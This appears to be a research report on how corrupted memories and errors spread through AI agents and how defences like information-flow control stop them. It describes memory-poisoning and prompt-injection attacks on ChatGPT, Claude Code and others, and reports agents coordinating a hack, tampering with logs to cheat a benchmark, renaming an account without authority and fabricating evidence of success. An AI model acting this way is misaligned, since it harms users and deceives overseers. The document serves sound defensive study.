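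When an agent reuses its own output as evidence, its r rises. A wrong answer in the context makes another wrong answer more likely, and a flawed lesson can shape the next one. Forbidding reuse altogether would prevent agents from learning from experience. In these experiments, reasoning afresh at each step and storing only well-checked work each reduced the harm.

When an agent loses the original record, as happened with the context resets in Zhu and colleagues' memory experiment, it loses a way to correct the error and lower r, unless it can get the same information again from outside. The loss doesn't make the error larger by itself. Linking each memory to its source would keep correction possible, although the agent would still have to check the source.

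## How corrupted memory and goals become actions

The false note about invoices harms the owner only if the agent stores it, recalls it during a later task and then acts on it. The chance of all three is a product of conditional rates:

P(harmful act) = P(stored) × P(recalled, if stored) × P(acted on, if recalled)

Suppose an agent stores a certain kind of false claim 95% of the time, recalls it in 70% of later tasks once stored, and acts on it 70% of the time once recalled. The chance that one exposure affects a given later task is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 47%, even though each stage succeeds at least 70% of the time.

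Halving any one of the rates halves the result, so a developer can protect the agent at whichever stage is easiest to improve. However, the rates can be multiplied together only if each one covers just the cases that got through the previous stage.

### Repeated exposure

If each session independently has a 10% chance of a harmful act, the chance of at least one in 20 sessions is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

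Sessions that share a memory are rarely independent. Suppose 20% of agents have stored a false note, and those agents act on it in half of their sessions. The average is 10% per session, but the other 80% of agents never act on the note. The chance that an agent acts on it at least once in 20 sessions is therefore about 20%, much lower than if every session had an independent 10% chance. The expected number of harmful sessions per agent is two in both cases, but with the shared memory, a fifth of the agents account for all of them, with about ten each.

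Dependence between sessions can also raise the chance of at least one harmful act above 88%. If exactly one in every ten sessions involves an invoice, and an agent with the false note always sends the copy, 20 sessions will certainly include two harmful acts.

Repeated injection attempts weren't independent in the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 either. A series of attempts can also end early, because an owner who notices one strange invoice will probably delete the note.

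### The sleeper-memory study

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three rates for what they call sleeper memory poisoning. In this attack, a hostile document makes an assistant store a false memory about its user, and the memory affects a later conversation. As in MPBench, the attacker controls only what the assistant reads.

To measure storage, the researchers used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory the attacker wanted stored. The documents came from 15 sources and included news articles, legal filings and code. Of the false memories, 500 were meant to change what the assistant says, for example by inventing a preference for a brand. The other 200 were meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads exported files.

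The tests covered both main memory designs, the memory tool and the separate manager. The manager read only the user's question and the model's reply, so a false claim in the document had to appear in the reply before it could reach the manager.

To measure recall and use, the researchers tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions without the document. Half of the tests were conversations of three to six turns, and half were tasks in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. In each half, 100 requests were related to the false memory and 100 were not. The researchers put the memory in place even if the model being tested had refused to store it.

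The table gives the results in percent. "Answers" and "actions" refer to what the memory was meant to change. The last two columns cover related requests after the agent had recalled the memory.

| Model | Answers, stored by the model | Answers, stored by the manager | Actions, stored by the model | Actions, stored by the manager | Influenced the answer | Led to the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
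| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 85 | 80 |

Every model's storage rate was lower with the manager, which adds a second decision about what to save. In a smaller test that combined all six models, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the manager in the main experiment.

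Recall varied little between models. When another model selected the memories that fit a request, it chose the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it chose 3% to 8% of the memories about answers and 13% to 18% of those about actions. With actions, similarity search returned the false memory for at least 98% of unrelated tasks.

In the detailed results for related agent tasks, recall was 94% to 98%, and agents acted on 60% to 89% of the memories they recalled. The abstract describes the 60% to 89% range the same way, but the introduction describes it as the recall rate.

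### The model that resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored very few of the memories meant to change its actions. It often told the user that the document contained a hidden request and that it would not comply. When the other models stored nothing, they usually answered the user's question without mentioning the attack.

Part of the difference comes from the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when it ran with the prompts, document format and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant. Sonnet's actions remained fairly resistant to corruption even in more permissive setups, which suggests that its training also helped.

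Sonnet's resistance was much weaker once the memory was in place. It acted on 60% of the recalled memories in related tasks, though this was still the lowest rate of the six models. It also did not resist every kind of false memory, since it stored most of the ones about answers when it had its own tool.

The ranking of models also depends on the attack. With an older attack based on a fake user review, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 stored less than 5% of the false memories and looked almost as safe as Sonnet. Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek stored between 37% and 79% with their own tools.

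The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the companies' public websites. The attacks stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The researchers had selected attacks that had already succeeded, so these results show that the attacks also work on real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

### Following an attack to the end

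Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated how often the same attack got through all three stages, counting every failure to store the memory as a failure of the whole attack. They left DeepSeek out of this analysis. The table shows the percentages for related requests when a separate model selected the memories to recall.

| Model | Actions: stored | Recalled, if stored | Acted on, if recalled | Whole path, actions | Whole path, answers |
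|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60.0 | 73.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66.0 | 69.0 |

For unrelated requests, the whole attack succeeded at most 1% of the time with answers and 5% with actions.

Sonnet's 100% rate of acting on recalled memories is based on only three cases. Some storage rates also differ from those in the main experiment. GPT-5.4, for example, stored about 80% of the memories about actions here, compared with 97% there. Combining a storage rate from one table with a rate of use from the other would therefore be a mistake.

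### Why separate tests can mislead

The researchers had good reason to test the stages separately, because a resistant model like Sonnet would have stored too few corrupted memories itself for them to measure recall and use.

But multiplying the average rates for each step can give the wrong overall risk, even if each rate is accurate. Suppose an agent always recalls what it has stored, and half of the memories an attacker tries to plant concern data theft. The agent stores 20% of these and acts on 80% of those it stores. The other half concern harmless-looking preferences. The agent stores 80% of these and acts on 20% of those it stores. Averaged across the two kinds, the rates for storage and use are both 50%, which suggests an overall risk of 25%. The actual risk is 16% for each kind, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

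The error can also go the other way. If the agent stored one kind 80% of the time and acted on 80% of what it stored, and both rates were 20% for the other kind, the averages would be the same but the actual risk would be 34%.

Gemini showed signs of such a mismatch in the study. It was less likely to store memories about stealing data than memories about sabotage, but more likely to act on them once they were stored. Averaged over several attacks and defences, it stored 8.7% of the memories about stealing data and 14.3% of those about sabotage. When the researchers put the memories in place themselves, it acted on 66.7% and 48.0% of them, respectively.

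### What turns a belief into an act

Relevance to the task had the largest effect in the study. Across all six models, agents acted on 78.8% of the false memories when the task was related to them and 12.2% when it was not. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a relevant memory looks like useful context, so the agent can act on it while still appearing to do what the user asked. For example, a note about copying invoices would look relevant to a task about sending one.

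An agent can act on a false belief only with the tools it has. An assistant without access to email can tell the owner that she wants her invoices copied, but it can't send the copy. In the study, agents acted on false memories in 27 of 30 server administration tests but only 5 of 54 social media tests. Pulipaka and colleagues think the attack works best when the legitimate task already involves system actions, communication or files. The pattern isn't consistent, because agents that handled customer records or online shops were also less affected than most. The 30 server tests cover six models, so they probably include only five different tasks.

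A confirmation step multiplies the risk by the chance that the owner misses the error. If she reviews every invoice before it goes out and catches 80% of the false copies, the 47% risk in the first example falls to about 9%. This works only if she can see what is wrong. If the agent asks "Shall I send the invoice?" without listing the recipients, she will usually say yes. A false memory can also lead the agent to skip confirmation, for example if it records that the owner has already approved all copies to that address.

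How much damage an act does depends partly on whether it can be undone. The owner can delete a draft email, and she may be able to cancel an order before it ships, but she can't undo the disclosure once a stranger has read an invoice. Even a reversible act does lasting damage if nobody notices it in time. The study's rates don't measure damage, because they count attempts as well as completed acts, and all the acts took place in a simulation.

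### How results come back as inputs

After an agent acts, it may observe the result, which sometimes helps it correct the error. For example, if the outside address doesn't exist, the copy bounces and the agent has a reason to check its note. But if the address works, nothing prompts the agent to doubt the note.

The owner's sent mail now also contains an invoice copied to the outside address. If the agent uses last month's invoice as a template for this month's, it may copy that address again, even after somebody has deleted the note. The error has moved from the agent's memory to its surroundings, so searching the memory won't find it.

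An agent that acts on a false belief can create evidence that seems to support it. Suppose a vending agent wrongly believes that customers love a certain drink and gives it half of the machine's slots. The drink will probably account for a large share of sales because customers have fewer alternatives. The sales figures are accurate, but the agent may take them as proof that it was right.

An action can also let an attacker send an agent more instructions. Embrace the Red's *AI Domination* describes a demonstration in which compromised ChatGPT instances joined a central system that sent them new instructions over time. The attacker had to plant only the first instruction, because the later ones came from that system.

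A stored preference for a source may have a similar effect with less effort. An assistant that regards a website as authoritative will probably use it more often. Microsoft (2026) warns that the assistant may also trust the site's comments and forums, where anyone can write. A memory that a company planted for advertising could therefore make the assistant more likely to believe a stranger's comment.

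### Spread between agents

If several agents share a memory, one false note can reach all of them, and the agent that acts on it may not be the one that stored it. In the separate tests, Kimi stored 81% of the false memories about actions. Sonnet stored very few, but in related tasks, where recall was 94%, it acted on 60% of those it recalled. If Kimi wrote to a memory that Sonnet used, these figures would give a risk of about 46% (0.81 × 0.94 × 0.60), compared with 3% for Sonnet on its own.

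The researchers did not test a shared memory, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that an agent's resistance to storing false claims protects it only if the other agents that write to its memory are just as resistant.

Agents with separate memories can affect each other through emails, documents and code. Suppose each affected agent leaves a false claim where n other agents will read it, and each reader becomes affected with probability p. One affected agent then affects n × p others on average. If n is 10 and p is 0.05, that average is 0.5, and a chain that starts with one agent reaches an average of two agents, including the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If p is 0.2 instead, the average is 2, so the number of newly affected agents doubles each round until few unaffected ones remain.

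Some evidence exists about the first half of this process. Tests by Pulipaka and colleagues included 45 false memories that directed agents to spread something or target other people. Depending on the model, agents did so or tried to in 26.7% to 46.7% of cases. These rates describe only the first agent, so they don't give a value for p.

Dividing an assistant into separate models doesn't always stop malicious instructions from spreading between them. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, ChatGPT used a second model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, presumably to reduce the risk from hostile pages. Tenable's researchers got around this by making SearchGPT include instructions for ChatGPT in its output. This let them both add and extract memories.

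The largest real case of agents influencing one another occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation of the incident, conducted at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used the board, each from a separate sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

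The agents were working on a test called ExploitGym. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, which included trying to tamper with logs.

A message board that many agents can read and write to is a kind of shared memory, and this one let agents that should have been isolated pursue a common project that nobody had assigned. It is less clear how many agents changed their aims because of what they read, since agents with similar training, working on the same test, might have tried to cheat anyway. Separating the two explanations would require comparing individual agents' aims before and after they read the board, or running similar agents without it.

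### Demonstrations, attempts and harm

Researchers have shown that attacks on memory succeed in products people use, and companies have tried to plant memories in real users' assistants. It is much less clear how often this has harmed anyone.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told OpenAI in May 2024 that outsiders could add memories to ChatGPT. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, his post on Embrace the Red, describes how he did this with a document in a connected cloud drive and with an uploaded image. His first attempt with a web page failed, and the two methods he later found for web pages worked unreliably. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

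In Rehberger's next demonstration, described in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a web page planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the instruction made the app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to his server, including in new chats.

The leak depended on a second weakness. An attacker could make the app load images from an outside server and include the user's data in the request. OpenAI fixed this in September 2024, which made a recalled memory less likely to cause a leak because it could no longer send data out by that route. Websites could still plant memories just as easily.

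Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the user asked the agent to set up a software project. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. One package ran a script that rewrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer and changed its settings so that the attack survived a restart.

When the researchers asked where to store an API key, which is a password for software, the agent recommended putting it in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it. The agent gave no security warning and offered to create the files.

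This attack needed more access than a hostile email does, because the attacker's program had to run on the user's computer. The user had approved the installation, so the confirmation step did not help. The program could have done damage without touching the agent's memory, but changing the memory made the agent give bad advice in other projects. A user might follow that advice without connecting it to the installation.

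Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing users' memories from the system prompt, where they had the same authority as the developer's instructions. It also told Cisco that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, calls the attack MemoryTrap in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. He says it shows how one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. Cisco's demonstration supports the claim about sessions, but it ran on one user's computer and did not measure spread to other users.

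The best evidence of attempts on real users comes from Microsoft. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts with which 31 real businesses, in fields including health and finance, tried to make an assistant remember them favourably. Most were instructions to treat the company's site as a trusted source, and the most aggressive added whole passages of advertising.

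The prompts were typically behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company. The assistant received the whole message as if the user had written it, so training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not help much.

Microsoft counted only prompts, so its count doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the memory or whether any of them later gave a different recommendation. Microsoft says that the prompts' success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted memory is fictional.

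Some of the clearest harm has come from agents that no outsider had attacked. OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails after apparently losing her instruction to wait, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. The lack of confirmed victims of planted memories is weak evidence that such attacks fail, because someone whose assistant recommends a slightly worse product has little reason to suspect a button they clicked weeks earlier.

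## Tracing a failure back to its origin

A failed run often looks fine until near the end, when a test fails or the agent gives up. The symptom is the step t₁ at which the error becomes visible as a failure, and the origin is the step t₀ at which the error first entered the agent's state. The distance between them is t₁ − t₀. Dividing this distance by the length of the run makes short and long runs comparable.

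The research agent mistook Bumble Bee Seafoods for Coca-Cola on turn 5 and gave up on turn 47, 42 turns later, or 89% of the run. Someone who read only the last few turns would see a search for a song and might conclude the agent was bad at searching.

The step whose correction would have saved the run, often called the decisive step, may not be the origin of the failure. A false assumption in an agent's plan might do no harm until a later step relies on it. The plan is then the origin, but checking the assumption at the later step would have been enough to save the run. Some mistakes are neither the origin nor the decisive step. The research agent also chose the wrong band on turn 9, but correcting only that would not have helped, because it would still have been looking for a song that mentions Coca-Cola.

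### The renamed account

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then download the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the directory. It then sent a different colleague its question, addressed to Alex, and waited.

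Everything that determined the result happened in the first 17 of the run's 98 turns. For the remaining 81, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Two observations had contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent acted on neither. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing downloaded and the account still renamed.

Wang and colleagues place the origin at the agent's decision to rename the account, which it had no authority to do. But undoing the rename would not have delivered the question to Alex. To finish the task, the agent had to message the right person, which it could have done at any point during the wait. That message would not have undone the unauthorised change to the company's records, so the run contains two separate failures.

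### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 runs to their origins, but that run was not among them. Who&When, a public collection of failures by teams of agents answering research questions, supplied 88 of the runs, and a second collection supplied 7. A Claude model read each log in full and recorded where the error entered, what evidence contradicted it, whether anyone noticed, and what happened next.

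In the Who&When runs, the median failure originated 18% of the way through the run. The median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps, which amounted to 67% of the run because many of these runs had only about ten steps. The longest distance was 126 steps.

In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first affected what the researchers call task and knowledge state, which includes the agents' goals, plans, context and individual memories. The table shows how the errors began.

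| Kind of origin | Runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| A fabricated fact, result or tool argument | 25 |
| An observation that the agent misread or dropped | 10 |
| A fault in coordination between agents | 8 |
| A fault in the interface with a tool | 7 |
| A defective task description | 4 |
| A fault in an external system | 1 |

Few of these failures began with a false input, and it is hard to tell from the symptom how a failure began. In 44 runs, an agent approved something it should have rejected. The origin was a wrong decision in 16 of these runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2.

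People had already marked the decisive step in each Who&When run. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, the reason was usually that the plan or list of facts already contained the assumption the marked step relied on. When it chose a later one, the agents had usually repaired the marked mistake and then failed because of another. Looking for a single origin can be misleading, since 34 of the 95 runs had a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure.

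Sometimes the software around the agents was at fault. A text search of all the Who&When logs found that a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs.

That result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, but most of the others do. The researchers did not measure how far human annotators would agree with its records. They compared the origins it identified with the human labels, and 59% were within one step, but the labels answer a slightly different question. All the runs took place in sandboxes, so they are poor evidence about damage to outside systems as well as about attacks.

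### Evidence that agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of these, the evidence was already in the log when the error entered. In 60 of the 68 (88%), the agents received the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 of those 60 runs they never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

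An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to some kind of trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

The sample contains only failures, so the absence of complete repairs doesn't show that agents rarely recover from errors. Suppose 100 runs contain an error, and agents fix it in 60 of them and go on to succeed. A study of only the other 40 may find no complete repairs, although agents repaired most of the errors. Measuring how often agents recover requires including successful runs as well.

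### When coding agents fail to recover

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs in which seven models carried out tasks in a command-line terminal. Of these runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

Visible error signals were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, while it did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of failed runs. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it counts responses over the whole of a successful run but only up to the point of no recovery in a failed one.

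Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (step 16). The median run was 27 steps long. Although the first two medians are five steps apart, the median gap between those points within a run was only one step, so the typical agent had little time to recover. The gap was zero in 39% of runs and more than ten steps in 239 runs. The point of no recovery describes what the agent did, and a better agent might have recovered after it.

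In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent took the lack of output as success and built the whole site in the wrong folder. It saw an error only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. The empty output was an accurate observation, and the false belief came from how the agent interpreted it.

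In 26% of failed runs, the agent cited fabricated evidence to claim success, usually at or after the point of no recovery. An agent's final report may therefore give no sign that anything went wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels in this study, and two people then checked each failed run and decided every final label. They agreed closely (0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect), though working from the same draft may have raised their agreement. Most of the models studied are from 2025, so current agents may fail at different points.

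The distance can be much greater in longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs with human labels, the decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end. In 28.4% of the runs, more than 100 steps followed it.

### Ignored and missing information

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of available information, 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9.4% mostly to obstacles in the environment. Their definition of available information includes facts the agent could have looked up but didn't, so the 57.9% fits the large amount of unused evidence in the 95 runs less closely than it seems to. Unchecked assumptions were the largest group of errors, at 30.7%. Neglected requirements, misread outputs and ignored warnings, which clearly involve something the agent had already received, add up to only 23.4%.

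*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) separates information an agent overlooked from information it never obtained. The paper examines 30 failures by a GPT-5 mini agent on each of two tests. In simulated household tasks, the agent had overlooked information in 20 failures and lacked it in 8. In tasks that used everyday apps, the two problems were about equally common, with 10 and 11 failures respectively.

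Where an agent fails also depends on who has the information. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), agents with centralised access to information often failed after obtaining what they needed (23 of 36 failures in one version and 25 of 56 in another). When the information was spread among several simulated people, the agent approached the right person but didn't get what it needed in 72 of 118 failed runs. Errors by the simulated people may have caused some of these 72 failures.

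Research questions are another exception. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures on GAIA, a set of such questions, typically happened because the agent never retrieved the evidence it needed. Many of the Who&When runs also used GAIA questions, yet most contained unused evidence against the error. These findings are compatible, because an agent can have enough evidence to know its answer is wrong but not enough to find the right one.

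### Errors inside memory systems

The log of a failed session may begin after the origin of the failure. If the invoice agent sends a copy in March because of a note it saved in February, the March log won't show how the note got into the agent's memory.

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records every operation that creates, changes or retrieves a memory, and links each operation to its inputs and outputs. An investigator can then follow a fact from the original message to the wrong answer, even across sessions.

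The researchers looked for the "earliest decisive faulty operation", meaning an operation whose inputs were all correct and whose corrected output would have led to the right answer if every later operation had also worked properly. They judged this from the records without rerunning the system, partly because a rerun could fail again for a different reason.

People identified the faulty operation in each of 160 failures from four memory systems. Mem0 often went wrong when it extracted or updated memories. It tended to drop fine details, and it sometimes changed a memory's date but not its content. EverMemOS made few extraction errors but often failed to retrieve the right memories. All four systems also gave some wrong answers even when the model had been given the relevant memories.

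Finding these operations automatically was difficult. GPT-5.4 identified the right operation in 5% of Mem0's failures when it read the log as one long text, and in 59% when it followed the links between operations. The plain log left out many early operations, so the model tended to pick late ones. For EverMemOS, however, following links found 7.5% of the faulty operations, while a text search of the records found 35%. The best method overall found 46.25%.

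These were failures to answer questions about past conversations, and the investigating model knew the right answers. Someone investigating a real agent may not.

### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested diagnoses by restarting a coding agent partway through its own failed runs. They recreated the files as they had been after a given step, let the agent continue many times, and counted how often it succeeded. This estimates V(hₜ), the chance of success given the history h up to step t. The loss at step t is:

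Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Suppose an agent normally completes a task 60% of the time. In one failed run, its chance of success is 55% after step 9 and 10% after step 10, and it later falls to zero. Step 10 accounts for 45 of the 60 percentage points lost, or 75%.

The researchers applied this to 47 failed runs, restarting the agent an average of 331 times per run. Four language models had separately marked the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of their 162 labels matched the step with the largest loss, and in 66% of cases the marked step had no measured loss. Two of the models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. When the researchers tested 10 of the steps marked by a human annotator, 5 also showed no loss.

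Some of those labels may still mark real errors. If an agent nearly always makes the same mistake at a certain point, its chance of success is already low before it gets there, so the mistake barely lowers it further. An error that the agent usually repairs also barely lowers it. The researchers also used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a marked step, so random variation could hide a small drop. Their method finds where this particular agent lost its chance of success, which may not be where a false belief entered.

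The method works best on tasks that the agent sometimes completes, and the 47 runs came from at most 21 such tasks. The researchers could not exactly replay about a quarter of the runs they tried to recreate, even in a closed coding environment. A run in which the agent emailed a real person would be even harder to replay.

### Failed runs and planted errors

An experimenter who plants an error knows where it started and can compare that run with one without the error, as Xiao and colleagues did with wrong replies. This measures P(failure | error), the chance that a given error causes a failure. A collection of failed runs gives P(error | failure), the share of failures in which that error occurred. An error that appears in most failed runs could still be fairly harmless if it appears just as often in successful ones.

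Errors planted in an agent's runs can't show which errors agents make on their own. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) created 303 failed runs by adding errors of ten types, in roughly equal numbers, to runs that had succeeded. Among the 95 natural failures, wrong decisions were 40 times as common as faults in external systems, a difference that a test with equal numbers of each type would not show. Adding one error to a successful run also leaves out the combinations of faults that occur in practice.

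Planted errors are useful for testing diagnostic methods because the step where the error entered is known. When GPT-5.1 read a whole run at once, it named the exact step in about 3% of the planted cases and came within three steps in 19%. Bi and colleagues' method, which checks for each type of failure separately, found the exact step about 30% of the time. In natural failures, some of the diagnostic model's apparent mistakes were disagreements about what to look for. The model often named a later step in the same chain of errors, while the human label marked the start.

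Agents ignored contradicting evidence in most of the 95 failures, but the agent in Zhu and colleagues' memory experiment often caught an altered fact while it still had such evidence. These findings can seem to conflict because the runs were selected differently. The 95 runs had all failed, so they were more likely to include agents ignoring evidence, whereas the experiment started from successful runs, in which the agent was more likely to use it. Restarting the same runs with and without the contradicting evidence could settle how much it matters.

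## Stopping and repairing corruption along the path

Developers can try to stop a corrupted input when the agent reads it, when it saves a memory and when it acts. If those defences fail, they can try to repair the damage. Stopping an error early protects everything that would have depended on it, but it also tends to restrict the agent most, because the facts an agent needs arrive by the same route as the attacks.

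### Labelling what the agent reads

Information-flow control, an established computer security technique, labels each piece of data and uses the labels to decide where the data can go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, in which data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret.

Anything the agent produces gets the strictest label among its inputs. If ⊔ means "the stricter of the two", then:

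label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ label(input₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(inputₙ)

A summary of nine trusted messages and one untrusted message is treated as untrusted. This rule is deliberately cautious because it is hard to tell exactly which inputs shaped a model's output.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to enforce two policies. An agent may take a sensitive action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Ordinary software checks both policies before each tool call, so persuasive wording has no effect on the check.

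In the invoice example, the owner's request is trusted but the body of the email isn't, since anyone could have written it. Once an ordinary agent has read the email, its whole context is untrusted, so the policy stops it from sending any mail. This blocks the copy to the outside address, but it also blocks the client's invoice.

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built, avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans. The software stores the body of the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, so the planning model's context remains trusted. If the task requires reading the text, a separate model with no tools reads it, and the software stores that model's answer in another untrusted variable.

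The agent can then send the invoice, taking the client's name from the owner's request and the address from her contacts. The policy can allow untrusted text in a message but require a trusted recipient, which would rule out the outside address because it appears only in the hidden email. If the agent saved the false preference as a note, the note would be untrusted too. The agent couldn't use it to add a recipient next month, provided the memory system had stored the untrusted label with the note.

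Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what the untrusted text contains, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no, which limits an attacker's influence to one bit. The attacker might still get an unwanted meeting onto the calendar, so the developer has to decide which actions can safely depend on that bit.

### What the labels cost

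Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no defences, 152 attacks succeeded, but none did with the policies switched on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without any attacks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
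| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the policies cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%. With the policies in place, FIDES reached only 50%.

Some of the loss comes from the model, since GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that brought untrusted data into its context. When Costa and colleagues replaced it with o1, a model that reasons before answering, FIDES's success rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

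A better model can't remove the rest of the loss. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment the user wanted. An agent that works with emails and web pages for weeks has the same problem on a larger scale, because almost everything it knows may eventually depend on something a stranger wrote. Developers can declare some sources trusted, such as sender addresses that a mail server has authenticated, but an attacker who compromises one of those sources also gets past the policy.

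Labels also can't ensure that the agent's information is correct. The owner's price list may be trusted but out of date. In the delivery example, the supplier's email was accurate and the agent created the false belief itself. One task in Costa and colleagues' tests was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The amount was trusted data, so the policy allowed the change.

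The separate model can also return a false summary. For instance, a hostile email could make it return an empty one, which the planner would pass on without inspecting it. The count of zero successful attacks doesn't cover such attacks, because Costa and colleagues excluded those that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data.

### Separating the reader from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also sends untrusted content to a model that can't use tools. Only structured summaries that pass a policy check go back to the planner. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for an unprotected agent. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and the drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a stronger one.

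The AgentSys design lets the agent change course more freely during a task. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies what information it needs, such as a name and an email address. A short-lived worker agent extracts this information from the raw result, which never enters the main agent's context.

The worker can also call tools. If a call could change something outside the agent, another model first compares it with the user's request. This checker sees the list of calls but not the raw text, so instructions in a hostile email can't reach it directly. If the checker rejects the call, another model deletes anything in the text that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again a limited number of times.

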